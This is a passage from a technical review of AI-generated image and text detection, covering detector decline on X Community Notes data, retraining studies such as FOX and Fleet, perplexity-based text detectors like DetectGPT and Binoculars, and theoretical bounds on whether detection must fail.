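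Those detectors had learned from complete generated pictures. They may also have used traces that the diffusion model leaves in the grid before decoding, which would differ between the three generators. Gushchin and colleagues caution that their comparison can't separate the effect of a generator's design from the effects of its training or of how they selected the pictures.

Newer decoders also fill in less detail. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 store 16 numbers in each grid cell instead of four, so the decoder outputs only 12 numbers for each one it receives. If the trace comes from the detail the decoder fills in, it should be getting weaker.

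### Three years of fakes on X

Detectors that nobody retrains have got worse. The longest record comes from X, where volunteers called Community Notes contributors add context to posts they consider misleading, and other users rate the notes. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) collected the notes from January 2021 to January 2026, kept 1.8 million that called a post misleading, and searched them for words such as "photo" or "footage". The resulting dataset, CONVEX, has about 66,000 notes on images and 86,000 on videos.

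Chrysidis and colleagues then identified which images were AI-generated. They searched each note for phrases such as "AI-generated" or "photoshopped". They also used Gemma 3, an open model from Google that accepts images and text, to classify each case from the post, the image and the note. When the two results disagreed, Gemma classified the case again with the keyword result as a hint, and the majority of the three answers became the label. The researchers also labelled 600 image and video cases by hand. Their labels agreed with the automatic ones for 91% of the AI-generated images and 92% of the miscaptioned ones.

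The test set contained 10,866 AI-generated images posted between 2023 and 2025 and an equal number of miscaptioned images (genuine pictures with a false story attached) from the same years. Both kinds had been posted on X, so detectors could not use the platform's compression to tell them apart.

Chrysidis and colleagues tested three specialised detectors and three general models that answer questions about images, without training any of them further. The table shows the four with published scores for both the first and last half-years.

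| Detector | Type | TPR, early 2023 | TPR, late 2025 | FPR, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | Specialised | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% |
| B-Free | Specialised | 70.7% | 41.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 | General | 82.2% | 62.2% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | General | 61.1% | 45.7% | 21.2% |

The false positive rate changed little over the three years, so almost all of the loss came from missed fakes. RINE's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 54.0%. If half of the images in each period were fake, its edge fell from 0.48 to 0.08, barely better than chance. Gemma's edge fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Even in 2023, none of the four detectors was good enough for a picture desk, because each flagged between a fifth and a third of the genuine images as fake.

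Faults in the labels don't easily explain the decline. If every wrong label put an image in the opposite class, a perfect detector would have an edge of about 0.83 on this test set. Wrong labels lower all the scores, but they could produce a downward trend only if the labels got worse each year. Gemma also helped write the labels it was later tested on, which probably raised its score. GPT-5-mini took no part in the labelling and still had the highest overall accuracy, at 69.9%.

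The choice of images is a bigger problem. CONVEX contains only fakes that somebody noticed, and detectors may do even worse on those that fooled every reader. What people notice may also have changed as they got used to AI images. Chrysidis and colleagues point out that the general models may have been trained on some of the test images. That would be most likely for the oldest images, so it could exaggerate the decline.

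General models and specialised detectors failed on different images. The general models labelled a clean-looking picture of the Pope with a rainbow flag as AI-generated, perhaps because the scene is implausible, but all three specialised detectors missed it. The specialised detectors caught a picture of former President Biden that the general models missed. Its setting would be unremarkable to anyone who didn't recognise him. General models can keep some of their advantage when pixel artifacts change, as long as people keep faking unlikely events.

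*Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* found the same pattern in a more controlled setting. It trained five detectors on art from two older latent diffusion models and tested them on 10,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in ten art styles. The detectors classified many of these pictures as human work but rarely flagged human art as AI-generated.

Chrysidis and colleagues attribute the decline on X to more realistic and more varied generators. But outdated detectors could produce the same decline, and only retraining them can distinguish that cause from shrinking artifacts.

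### What retraining recovers

Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues published such a test in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026). They built a detector, FOX, on DINOv3 and retrained several older detectors on the same data.

Of the 360,000 fake images in FOX's training data, 98.4% were genuine photographs altered by a single model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The rest came from an editing model called ICEdit and from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. FOX had an AUC of 0.961 on images from 33 other generators and 0.934 on images from the 14 newest of these, which came out after December 2024. The AUC of 0.974 in the abstract is for a different selection of 14 generators.

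FOX had some indirect help from other generators, because Giakoumoglou and colleagues used its score on Chameleon, a separate collection from 2024, to decide when to stop training. Stopping at the best Chameleon score gave an AUC of 0.997 on five older generators, compared with 0.950 when stopping at the best score on held-out images from FOX's own training data. Both versions scored 0.999 on the held-out images, so that score did not indicate which version would work better on other generators.

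The published scores for each generator can be used to roughly separate the effect of outdated detectors from the effect of shrinking artifacts. The table shows the average scores for the 14 newest generators and for the 19 older ones.

| Detector | AUC, 19 older generators | AUC, 14 newest generators | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE as published | 0.685 | 0.441 | 0.244 |
| RINE retrained | 0.870 | 0.837 | 0.033 |
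| FOX | 0.981 | 0.934 | 0.047 |
| Best of 12 detectors for each generator | 0.993 | 0.962 | 0.031 |

The published version of RINE did much worse on the newest generators than on the older ones. After retraining, mostly on one 2025 model, the gap was about a seventh as large, at about 0.03, so by this measure about six sevenths of the loss came from staleness. The last row takes the highest score for each generator from FOX, four retrained detectors and seven used as published, and the gap there is also about 0.03. This is the best estimate of shrinkage available from these results.

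The estimated 0.03 drop in AUC could be too high, because none of the retrained detectors had seen images from the generators in the test, and training on each generator's own images might recover part of the loss. The estimate could also be too low in practice, because at the low FPR a newsroom would need, a small drop in AUC can mean many more missed fakes. The genuine pictures in the test also came from five older collections, so a detector may have used differences between those collections and the new images that have nothing to do with generators.

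Retraining also worsened detection of images from older generators. RINE's AUC on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 0.915 to 0.820 because its new training data consisted almost entirely of images edited by Gemini.

Much of the remaining loss comes from one generator, FLUX.2 Klein, on which FOX scored 0.536, close to chance. Without it, FOX's average on the newest generators would be 0.965 instead of 0.934. FLUX.2 Klein's images can still be distinguished from photographs, since DeFake, a 2023 detector that uses both text and image features, scored 0.865 on them. The published RINE scored 0.119 because it nearly always rated the genuine photographs as more suspicious than the generated images. Reversing RINE's answers would have raised its score to 0.881, but nobody could have known in advance to do so.

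These scores also bear on whether better decoders leave weaker traces. FOX still scored an AUC of 0.999 on FLUX.1, which uses 16 numbers per cell. Black Forest Labs trained a new autoencoder for FLUX.2, so Klein's result is consistent with a weaker trace. But *Fleet*, discussed below, reports that another detector caught 99.0% of images from a different version of FLUX.2. Klein's result alone is not enough to show that traces weaken as decoders improve.

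Generators without an autoencoder's decoder were no harder to detect. FOX scored 0.998 on both GigaGAN and GLIDE, which removes noise from pixels directly. Both generators were at least three years old by then, and Giakoumoglou and colleagues did not test the newer PixelFlow or JetFormer. Developers of commercial systems rarely publish enough of the design to show whether a generator uses such a decoder.

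Detectors improved over this period too. Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared several frozen vision networks by training the same small classifier on top of each. On images from five older generators, the classifier using CLIP, the network that Ojha and colleagues had used, had an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.947 for DINOv2 and 0.988 for DINOv3. None of these networks was designed to find fakes. Meta trained the DINO models to describe differently cropped or blurred copies of a picture in the same way, which apparently preserves more of the evidence that helps identify fakes than CLIP's training to match pictures with captions. A drop in detection performance that seems to show artifacts shrinking may therefore disappear with a better network.

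A detector can have a good AUC but a poor threshold. FOX had an AUC of 0.900 on images from Adobe's Firefly, but its accuracy at the standard threshold was only 58.7%. Gushchin and colleagues found the same problem with DMID, which they had trained on REALIS. On a variant of FLUX.1-dev, it had an AUC of about 0.92 but detected only 35% of the images. Resetting the threshold, as Corvi and colleagues did, would have recovered much of the loss, but that requires some images known to come from the new generator.

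### Ten examples of a new generator

Fakes from a new generator can circulate before anyone has collected thousands of examples. In *Fleet*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked how much a detector can learn from ten examples. They assembled a benchmark, Treasure, with about 360,000 images covering 64 generators, 20 of them closed commercial systems.

The detector, also called Fleet, first trains on images from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, learning to send genuine and generated pictures through different internal channels. Realistic pictures from a new generator often activate the channels for genuine pictures, but a second round of training on a few examples from that generator corrects much of this. The second round also includes 1,000 images from the first to keep the detector from forgetting what it learned. It takes about half an hour per generator on eight graphics cards.

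On ByteDance's Seedream 4.0, ten examples raised Fleet's accuracy from 20.4% to 73.1%. Its average gain over the best existing detector, PLM, was smaller. PLM had learned from the same two old generators and saw no new examples. Over all 64 generators, it had a TPR of 76.6% and an FPR of 0.2%, for an edge of 0.76. Fleet with ten examples of each generator had a TPR of 88.2% and an FPR of 3.0%, for an edge of 0.85.

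Whether that is an improvement depends on the share of images that are fake. If 1% are fake, about 79% of PLM's flags would be right, compared with 23% of Fleet's. If 30% are fake, nearly all flags from either detector would be right, and Fleet would catch more fakes.

Images from some generators remained hard to detect. After ten examples, Fleet caught only 52.0% of images from Midjourney v7 and 62.4% from Midjourney v6.1. It caught 80.1% from Google's Nano Banana Pro, but with a false positive rate of 21%.

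Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained one detector on five generators in succession, with a few examples of each. This is close to testing each generation in turn. The edges below are calculated from their published accuracies, assuming these weight genuine and generated images equally.

| Generator, in order of training | Edge before its examples | Edge after its examples |
|---|---|---|
| StarGAN (2018) | 0.40 | 0.84 |
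| SDXL (2023) | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o (2025) | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| CogView4 (2025) | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Seedream 4.0 (2025) | 0.53 | 0.67 |

The edge after adaptation is lower for the three generators from 2025, but this may be because ten images are too few to learn from, not because the artifacts have shrunk. FOX, which had more training data but no examples from any Seedream model, had an AUC of 0.993 on Seedream 5.0, a later version. Images from that version therefore still contained enough evidence for a detector with more training data to identify them.

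The table also shows that adapting the detector to some generators helps it detect images from others. After four rounds of adaptation, but before seeing any Seedream images, the detector had an edge of 0.53 on them, which requires a TPR of at least 53%. Without those four rounds, Fleet's TPR was 20.4%. The edge on GPT-4o rose from 0.76 to 0.82 after the two later rounds, although neither used GPT-4o images. Accuracy on the original training generators stayed at 99.8%. In a longer sequence of 20 generators, each round again improved the score on the new generator and hardly changed accuracy on the original ones.

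### When a detector learns the dataset

Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that fixed detectors collapse on modern commercial generators, but their detailed results suggest a second explanation for some of the collapse. They ran PLM on Treasure and on AIGIBench, a 2025 benchmark with 25 generators, some of which are also in Treasure.

| Images | PLM's TPR in AIGIBench | PLM's TPR in Treasure |
|---|---|---|
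| FLUX.1-dev (2024) | 99.0% | 0.1% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| SDXL (2023) | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| DALL·E 3 (2023) | 0.2% | 0.1% |

PLM detected almost all StyleGAN3 images from one collection and none from the other, a difference that the generator's age can't explain. It also detected 98.6% of images from Nano Banana, none from Nano Banana Pro, and 99.5% from Alibaba's Qwen-Image, another 2025 model. Scores so close to 0% or 100% suggest that something preserves or removes the evidence across a whole batch of files. A likely cause is how the collectors resized or compressed the images, though Wang, Liu and colleagues did not test this.

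If so, part of Fleet's gain could have the same source. The ten examples come from the same batch as the test images, so the detector may learn from them to recognize traces of file preparation as well as traces of the generator. The genuine examples all came from one of the test's two collections of genuine images.

False positive rates vary between collections too. With the same settings, the detector FreqNet flagged 1.6% of the genuine pictures that AIGIBench pairs with ProGAN images, but 80% of those it pairs with Midjourney images. The CLIP-based detector by Ojha and colleagues flagged 1.1% and 50.6%, respectively. A new generator doesn't change a detector's FPR as long as the genuine photographs stay the same, but using the detector on another website or on photographs from other cameras can change the FPR more than years of new generators did on X.

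A detector that scores well on a popular benchmark can do barely better than chance on another. Gushchin and colleagues report that the published version of the detector RINE had an AUC of 0.973 on the widely used GenImage benchmark but 0.514 on Chameleon. They built the REALIS dataset to keep detectors from relying on shortcuts such as differences in subject, size or sharpness between real and fake pictures. They had a model describe each real picture, then used the description to generate several fakes of similar scenes. They applied the same limits on size, sharpness and other properties to real and fake pictures, and kept each real picture and its fakes together in either the training or the test data.

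The hardest part of REALIS, called Expert, includes only pictures with combinations of subject, composition and quality that were about equally common among genuine and generated pictures. This filter lowered the average AUC of existing detectors only from 0.826 to 0.809. Restricting the set to the hardest generators then lowered it to 0.723. Within Expert, the average AUC varied by about 0.31 across generators but by only 0.05 across content types. So once the obvious shortcuts are gone, detection depends far more on which generator made the picture than on what the picture shows.

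### Resizing, recompression and other processing

A picture that reaches a fact-checker has usually gone through several apps, each of which may shrink, crop or recompress it. To imitate this, Gushchin and colleagues altered each test picture with a random sequence of one to five operations from a list of 35. The list includes blur, JPEG compression, colour changes, repeated recompression, invisible watermarks and some deliberate attacks on detectors, so the results mostly reflect ordinary image processing but also some attempts at evasion.

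Detectors were tested as published and again after training on REALIS. The training included simple alterations such as JPEG compression, blur and cropping, but not the watermarks, the attacks or the long chains of recompression. The table gives AUCs on the Expert images from openly available generators.

| Detector | As published, clean images | Retrained, clean images | As published, processed images | Retrained, processed images |
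|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 0.547 | 0.851 | 0.443 | 0.634 |
| SPAI | 0.737 | 0.827 | 0.541 | 0.594 |
| DRCT | 0.656 | 0.826 | 0.535 | 0.685 |
| UFD | 0.440 | 0.823 | 0.422 | 0.752 |

On clean images, retraining helped all four detectors, and RINE gained about as much as it had in the test by Giakoumoglou and colleagues. After the images were processed, even the retrained detectors lost much of their advantage. Retrained RINE's AUC fell by 0.217, about seven times the gap that remained between older and newer generators after retraining in that other test. The two tests use different images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that processing an image now affects detection more than the age of the generator that made it.

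UFD's score fell the least, and its 0.752 was the highest on the processed images, though it scored slightly below the other three on clean ones. This is probably because it relies on coarser evidence than they do, as did the early GAN detectors trained on blurred and compressed images.

FOX also held up better than the detectors it was compared with under compression, shrinking, noise and blur. Giakoumoglou and colleagues think this may be because DINOv3's training included blurred and rescaled images. However, they applied one kind of damage at a time, which is an easier test than the chains of damage in REALIS.

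Gushchin and colleagues found the same problem in general models. They tested 18 configurations, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, without any special training. The median AUC was 0.625 on clean Expert images and 0.538 on processed ones. The largest Gemma 4 model scored highest on the processed images, at 0.622, but this was well below the retrained UFD's score.

Processing also produced false positives. Conventional detectors mostly missed more fakes and flagged more genuine photographs, though repeated compression mainly made them miss fakes. The general model in this comparison became more likely to call any image AI-generated, so it missed fewer fakes but flagged more genuine photographs. FOX also flagged some unprocessed genuine photographs. It mistook motion blur in a photograph of a cyclist, and grain in a dimly lit photograph of a chef, for the smooth skin of a generated image.

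Neural compression, which stores a picture with one network and restores it with another, mostly raised the conventional detectors' false positives. This is expected if the decoder leaves the trace, because the method processes a genuine photograph almost exactly as Liu and colleagues processed theirs. AI editing tools pose the same problem. Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out that many of them regenerate the whole picture to change one part of it. A real photograph may therefore carry a decoder's artifacts throughout, even if someone has only removed a lamp post from it.

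## Early text detectors and the dispute over whether detection must fail

Many of the artifacts in generated images come from the arithmetic that turns a small grid into pixels. Text has no such step, so a detector can use only the choice and order of the words. From 2019 on, researchers built detectors based on how language models choose words.

### How predictable a text is

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and then draws one at random, usually from among the likelier ones. After "She takes her coffee with", a model might give "milk" a probability of 40%, "sugar" 25% and "cardamom" 0.2%.

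The surprise of a word is −ln p, where p is its probability, so "milk" has a surprise of 0.92 and "cardamom" 6.21. The log-perplexity of a passage is the average surprise of its words. If the other nine words in a ten-word passage have a surprise of 1 each, the log-perplexity is 0.99 when the last word is "milk" and 1.52 when it is "cardamom". A low log-perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the passage, because people who like cardamom will mention it, while this model would do so only once in 500 times.

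*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) introduced a tool that colours each word of a text by its rank among a language model's predictions, with green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. Generated passages come out mostly green and yellow. Gehrmann and colleagues compared 50 articles from each of three human sources and three machine sources, two of which used OpenAI's GPT-2. A classifier based on the average probability of the words had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.87 for one based on the four colour groups. Human writers chose words outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the machines did. In a test with 35 students, the colours raised accuracy in spotting generated text from 54% to 72%.

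A person can also write predictably, though. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, dealt with this by comparing each passage with altered copies of itself. A second model replaces random two-word stretches until it has changed about 15% of the passage, and it does this 100 times. The score is

d = ln p(passage) − average of ln p(altered copies)

where p is the probability that the suspected generator gives to the whole text. A generator's own text tends to lie near a local peak of probability, so most changes make it less likely and d is large. Changes to human text may raise or lower the probability, so d is closer to zero.

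The table gives DetectGPT's AUC for four generators of increasing size. Size is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Generator | Parameters | News articles | Wikipedia paragraphs | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

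Average word probability alone did worse than DetectGPT on news, with a mean AUC of 0.83 over five generators compared with 0.97. But DetectGPT works best with probabilities from the model that wrote the text, and the company behind a chatbot may not provide them. When Mitchell and colleagues used a different model for scoring, performance fell.

### Allowing for an unknown prompt

A detector usually has to judge a text without the prompt that produced it. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result had a higher perplexity than the average human text, because the combination of capybaras and astrophysics is unexpected without the prompt.

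Their detector, Binoculars, accounts for this by using two closely related models. It divides the passage's log-perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely one model's predictions are, on average, under the other model at the same points in the text. An odd subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes little. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly labelled it as machine-made.

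Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's output at a false positive rate of 0.01%, without training on examples of generated text. If 1% of texts were machine-made and the human writing resembled that in the test, about 99% of its flags would be right. Hans and colleagues also scored 11 famous texts, and Binoculars classified three as machine-generated, including the US Constitution, which scored 0.76. The Constitution appeared so often in the training data of Binoculars' language models that its words were easy to predict.

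These signals have held up better on some newer models than on others. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) cites a test in which Binoculars had an AUC of only 0.55 on text from Anthropic's Claude but at least 0.88 on several other models. *DetectZoo* (2026) reports that plain word probability had an average AUC of 0.48 on six newer generators, slightly worse than guessing, while Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker version of DetectGPT, averaged 0.67. On one of the six, Qwen2-7B, word probability scored 0.30 because the human text was usually more predictable than the generated text, the reverse of what the method assumes. The image detector RINE had a similar reversal on FLUX.2 Klein.

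### OpenAI's withdrawn classifier

OpenAI released its own detector on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. The detector was a language model fine-tuned on pairs of human and machine texts about the same topics. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), it flagged 26% of the machine-written texts (TPR) and 9% of the human-written ones (FPR) in a set of difficult English texts, an edge of 0.17. At those rates, among 100 essays, 10 of them machine-written, it would on average flag about three of the machine-written essays and eight of the human-written ones.

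OpenAI warned that its classifier was very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters and could not judge highly predictable text, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, because the correct list is the same whether a person or a machine writes it. The company also said it was unclear whether detection had a long-term advantage. It withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

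OpenAI's withdrawal of its classifier is weak evidence that detection was impossible. Binoculars later detected most text from ChatGPT models of that year with almost no false positives. The two detectors were tested on different texts, and OpenAI had picked hard cases, but the large gap between their results suggests that the classifier missed much of the available evidence.

### The impossibility argument

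By then the dispute had moved to theory. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, asked how well the best possible detector could do. Their answer depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, which equals the largest edge any detector can have. At every threshold, then,

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

and the TPR can't exceed 1. The AUC is the average TPR over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, and averaging this limit gives

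AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For a TV of 0.2 the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and for a TV of 0.05 it is 0.549.

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.05 | 0.549 | 6% |

The last column matters more to a teacher. Even if half of the difference between human and machine text remains, a detector that accuses one honest student in 100 can catch at most about half of the students who cheat.

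The bound is mathematically sound and applies to any two distributions, but the TV between them has to be measured by experiment. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV will be smaller for more advanced models imitating human text, and they acknowledge that this assumption is hard to test.

The bound also means that TV is at least as large as any detector's edge. Binoculars had an edge of about 0.90 on ChatGPT's news articles, stories and essays, so TV was at least about 0.90 for those kinds of text. By this measure, ChatGPT's text was very far from human writing, even though ChatGPT is far more capable than GPT-2.

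### Do better models bring TV towards zero?

Sadasivan and colleagues gave two pieces of evidence for their assumption. For the first, they invented a tiny language of three-token sentences and trained small neural networks of different sizes on 20,000 of them. They could calculate TV exactly here, and it fell as the networks grew.

The second experiment used GPT-2 in four sizes. Real text has far too many possible sequences to count, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the order in which the groups appeared in GPT-2's output and in web text like its training data. The estimated TV fell as the model got larger, at every sequence length they tried. But replacing tokens with five group labels throws away most of the information, which can lower the true TV but never raise it. The trend shows that larger models matched the coarse pattern better, but the finer differences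 that detectors use could have shrunk more slowly.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect convergence. A language model's training minimises its average surprise at human text, and this average has two parts: the unpredictability of the writing itself, which no model can remove, and a reducible part that measures the model's error. The reducible part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) links it to detection through a standard result called Pinsker's inequality:

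TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

It concludes that detection is "a transient phenomenon" that ends when models come close enough to human writing.

How closely a model must match human text to escape detection depends on the text's length, because KL adds up over the words. Suppose the error is 0.01 per word. For a 500-word essay the total is 5, and the inequality gives an upper bound of 1.58 on TV, which is no limit because TV never exceeds 1. To guarantee a TV below 0.2 for the same essay, the error per word would have to fall to 0.00016, about a sixtieth as much. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* gives a related rule: under reasonable assumptions, halving the reducible error doubles how long a judge needs to tell the model from a person. After each halving, a 500-word essay would be about as hard to judge as a 250-word essay was before.

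A more capable model does not necessarily imitate people more closely. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* points out that a model can be superhuman and still easy to tell from a human. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) found that the further training developers use to make assistants useful also tends to make their text easier to detect. Mitchell and colleagues suspected for this reason that total variation distance (TV) might not closely track model size. In their view, a model that imitates people imperfectly in effect watermarks its own text.

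Their own results are mixed on this point. On Wikipedia paragraphs, DetectGPT's AUC fell from 0.99 for the smallest generator to 0.79 for the largest in the table. A shrinking TV would produce this fall, but so could a weakness of the method. An AUC of 0.79 still implies a TV of at least 0.35.

Later measurements also disagree. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) found no significant link between model size and detectability in three of four model families. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) reports that a current commercial detector flagged text from larger base models (models trained only to continue text) less often. In *LLMTrace* (2025), newer generators were if anything easier to detect, but the detectors' training data included few texts from the small, older models, which biased the comparison towards that result.

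*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) better separates the effect of the writer from that of the judge. It used three generations of language models in both roles. The oldest judges were right about 52% of the time, whichever generation wrote the text. The newest were right 94.6% of the time on text from the oldest writers and 91.5% on text from the newest. Changing the judge shifted accuracy by about 40 percentage points, while changing the writer shifted it by about 3. The small drop may mean that artifacts are shrinking, but anyone who relied on the oldest judges would have concluded that there was nothing to detect.

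### Many documents instead of one

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but apply it to collections of texts. A social media account posts many texts, for example, so an investigator can ask whether a machine wrote all of them. If TV is above zero for one text, it grows towards 1 as independent texts accumulate, and the limit on the AUC rises with it. According to their theorem, the number of texts needed is proportional to 1/TV², so halving the TV for a single text roughly quadruples that number.

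Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of human documents and 15% of AI documents, and an investigator has no other evidence. That difference is almost useless for judging a single document, but it becomes useful with 930 documents from the same source. The phrase would appear in about 93 of them if the source were human, with a standard deviation of 9, and in about 140 if it were AI, with a standard deviation of 11. A cut-off of 114 is about 2.3 standard deviations from both averages, so the investigator would wrongly flag about 1% of human sources and miss about 1% of AI sources. If the phrase appeared in only 12.5% of AI documents, the same error rates would require about 3,400 documents.

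The number of documents needed depends on the kind of difference as well as its size. If people never used the phrase and the AI used it in 5% of documents, TV for this phrase would again be 0.05. But 90 documents would be enough, because a single appearance would show that an AI wrote them, and an AI has only a 1% chance of avoiding the phrase in all 90. Chakraborty and colleagues' rule fits small shifts in common habits, but a rare, telltale mistake can be detected with far fewer documents.

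In one of their experiments, a simple classifier had an AUC of 0.73 on single passages and 0.97 on pairs of passages from the same source. The improvement supports the theory, but it is suspiciously large. If scores are normally distributed, two independent passages should raise the AUC only to about 0.81. Something else probably helped, perhaps the larger number of training examples that pairing creates.

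They also estimated that the AUC of the best possible detector rises from 0.58 when it compares single words to 0.97 when it compares six-word sequences. But they had only 500 human and 500 GPT-2 passages for each collection. Most six-word sequences occur once in a sample that small, so even two sets of human articles would share few of them and would look very different. This estimate therefore probably made TV look too large, while Sadasivan and colleagues' five groups of words probably made it look too small.

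### When the documents are not independent

The calculation of 930 documents assumes that they are independent. Osborn's odds for typewriters relied on a similar assumption, and it is doubtful here too, because documents on the same subject tend to use the same phrases. If the documents come in batches of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each batch, a standard formula from survey sampling multiplies the required number by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 1,770. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a second theorem for dependent texts, showing that dependence increases the number needed but never makes detection impossible.

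A person's lasting habits cause more trouble. Suppose humans use the phrase in 10% of documents on average, but one writer in ten uses it in 15%, exactly as often as the AI, and the rest use it in a little over 9%. More documents give the investigator a more precise rate for each account, but even a million can't separate those writers from the machines using this phrase alone. The false positive rate therefore can't go below 10% without the investigator missing the machines too. The remedy is to use many different features, since few people will share all of the AI's habits. The theorem doesn't give the number who do, so it has to be measured experimentally.

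An account can also mix human and AI writing. If a person writes half of its posts and the AI writes the other half, the phrase appears in 12.5% of them, and the investigator again needs 3,400 documents. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) derives the general result that a human-like share α reduces the useful difference from TV to (1 − α) × TV. This proof also assumes that the pieces are independent.

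Geng and Poibeau raise a difficulty for both sides, which is that "LLM-generated text" (text from a large language model) has no agreed definition. It may mean an essay from a one-line request, a translation, or a paragraph that a person wrote and a model polished, and each has its own distribution and therefore its own TV from human writing. They trace much of the disagreement between researchers to different assumptions about how people use the models. Human writing also changes, because people pick up words from the model-written text they read. A measured TV is therefore specific to a model, a way of using it, a length of text and a group of writers.

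### The same argument for images

Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to images in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, a study from ETH Zurich. They prove that if a generator's images have exactly the same distribution as real ones, no detector can do better than always guessing the more common class. The 2014 paper on GANs had reached much the same result for this case, where TV = 0.

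They ran experiments to find where detection is hardest before that point. They took 19 collections of images, shrank or padded the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, and trained a diffusion model of the same design from scratch on each. Then they trained six detectors per collection to tell its real images from generated ones. Four were small networks, two working on pixels and two on frequencies. The other two started from ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters that had been pretrained on photographs. They retrained only the last layer in one and the whole network in the other.

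The complexity measure is the size of a single PNG file containing all images of a collection, divided by their uncompressed size. Repetitive images compress well, so their ratio is low. The table shows seven of the 19 collections.

| Collection | Complexity | Accuracy, average of six detectors | Accuracy, smallest network on pixels | Accuracy, fully retrained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.163 | 81.7% | 80.3% | 96.0% |
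| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.395 | 76.3% | 72.6% | 94.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.530 | 98.0% | 92.7% | 100.0% |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 0.538 | 98.8% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.701 | 89.1% | 57.7% | 99.9% |
| OrganAMNIST (body scans) | 0.719 | 80.4% | 72.1% | 96.8% |
| Food101 (dishes) | 0.747 | 84.8% | 57.7% | 99.9% |

Images of medium complexity were the easiest to detect. The four collections with the highest average accuracy all had a complexity between 0.53 and 0.62. Aczel and colleagues explain that a generator learns simple images almost perfectly, while in very varied collections its mistakes look like natural variety. At medium complexity, the generator still makes mistakes, and the real images are regular enough that the mistakes stand out.

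The last column shows that the complex images did contain detectable artifacts. On CIFAR-10 and Food101, the smallest network was barely better than guessing, but the retrained ResNet-18 was almost perfect. Simple images remained harder, and even the strongest detector made some mistakes on them. Colour may be part of the reason. The five collections with the lowest average accuracy are all greyscale, and one of them, OrganAMNIST, is among the most complex of the 19. A greyscale picture has a third as many numbers as a colour picture of the same size, which leaves fewer places for an error.

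Higher resolution helped the detectors. Aczel and colleagues trained separate generators on OrganAMNIST at 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side. Detection accuracy rose slightly at 64 pixels, and all the detectors did very well at 128. The generators' quality scores worsened as the images grew, which suggests that they produced fine detail poorly. A larger image gives a detector more evidence, as a longer text does, but here the larger images were also harder to generate with the same design.

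Aczel and colleagues expect detectors to fail eventually, as generators approach perfect imitation. Their proof doesn't establish that any generator will reach that point, and their experiments couldn't test it because they used one design of diffusion model at one point in time. On the hardest collection, handwritten Japanese characters, the retrained ResNet-18 was still 93.8% accurate, an edge of about 0.88.

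## Text detection since 2024

Detection must fail if language models write exactly as people do, but companies mostly train chatbots to write text that users like. Models have become far more capable since 2024, yet a detector trained on a model's output can usually still recognise that model's text. Detectors have done worse on new models with a different style and on texts that a person and a model wrote together.

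### Why better writing can stay recognisable

Developers build an assistant in two stages. They train a base model to continue text of every kind, which pushes it to match the full range of human writing. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a scoring model to these preferences, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the result from drifting too far from the base model. The ideal outcome is

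new probability of a text = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z

where r is the text's score, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

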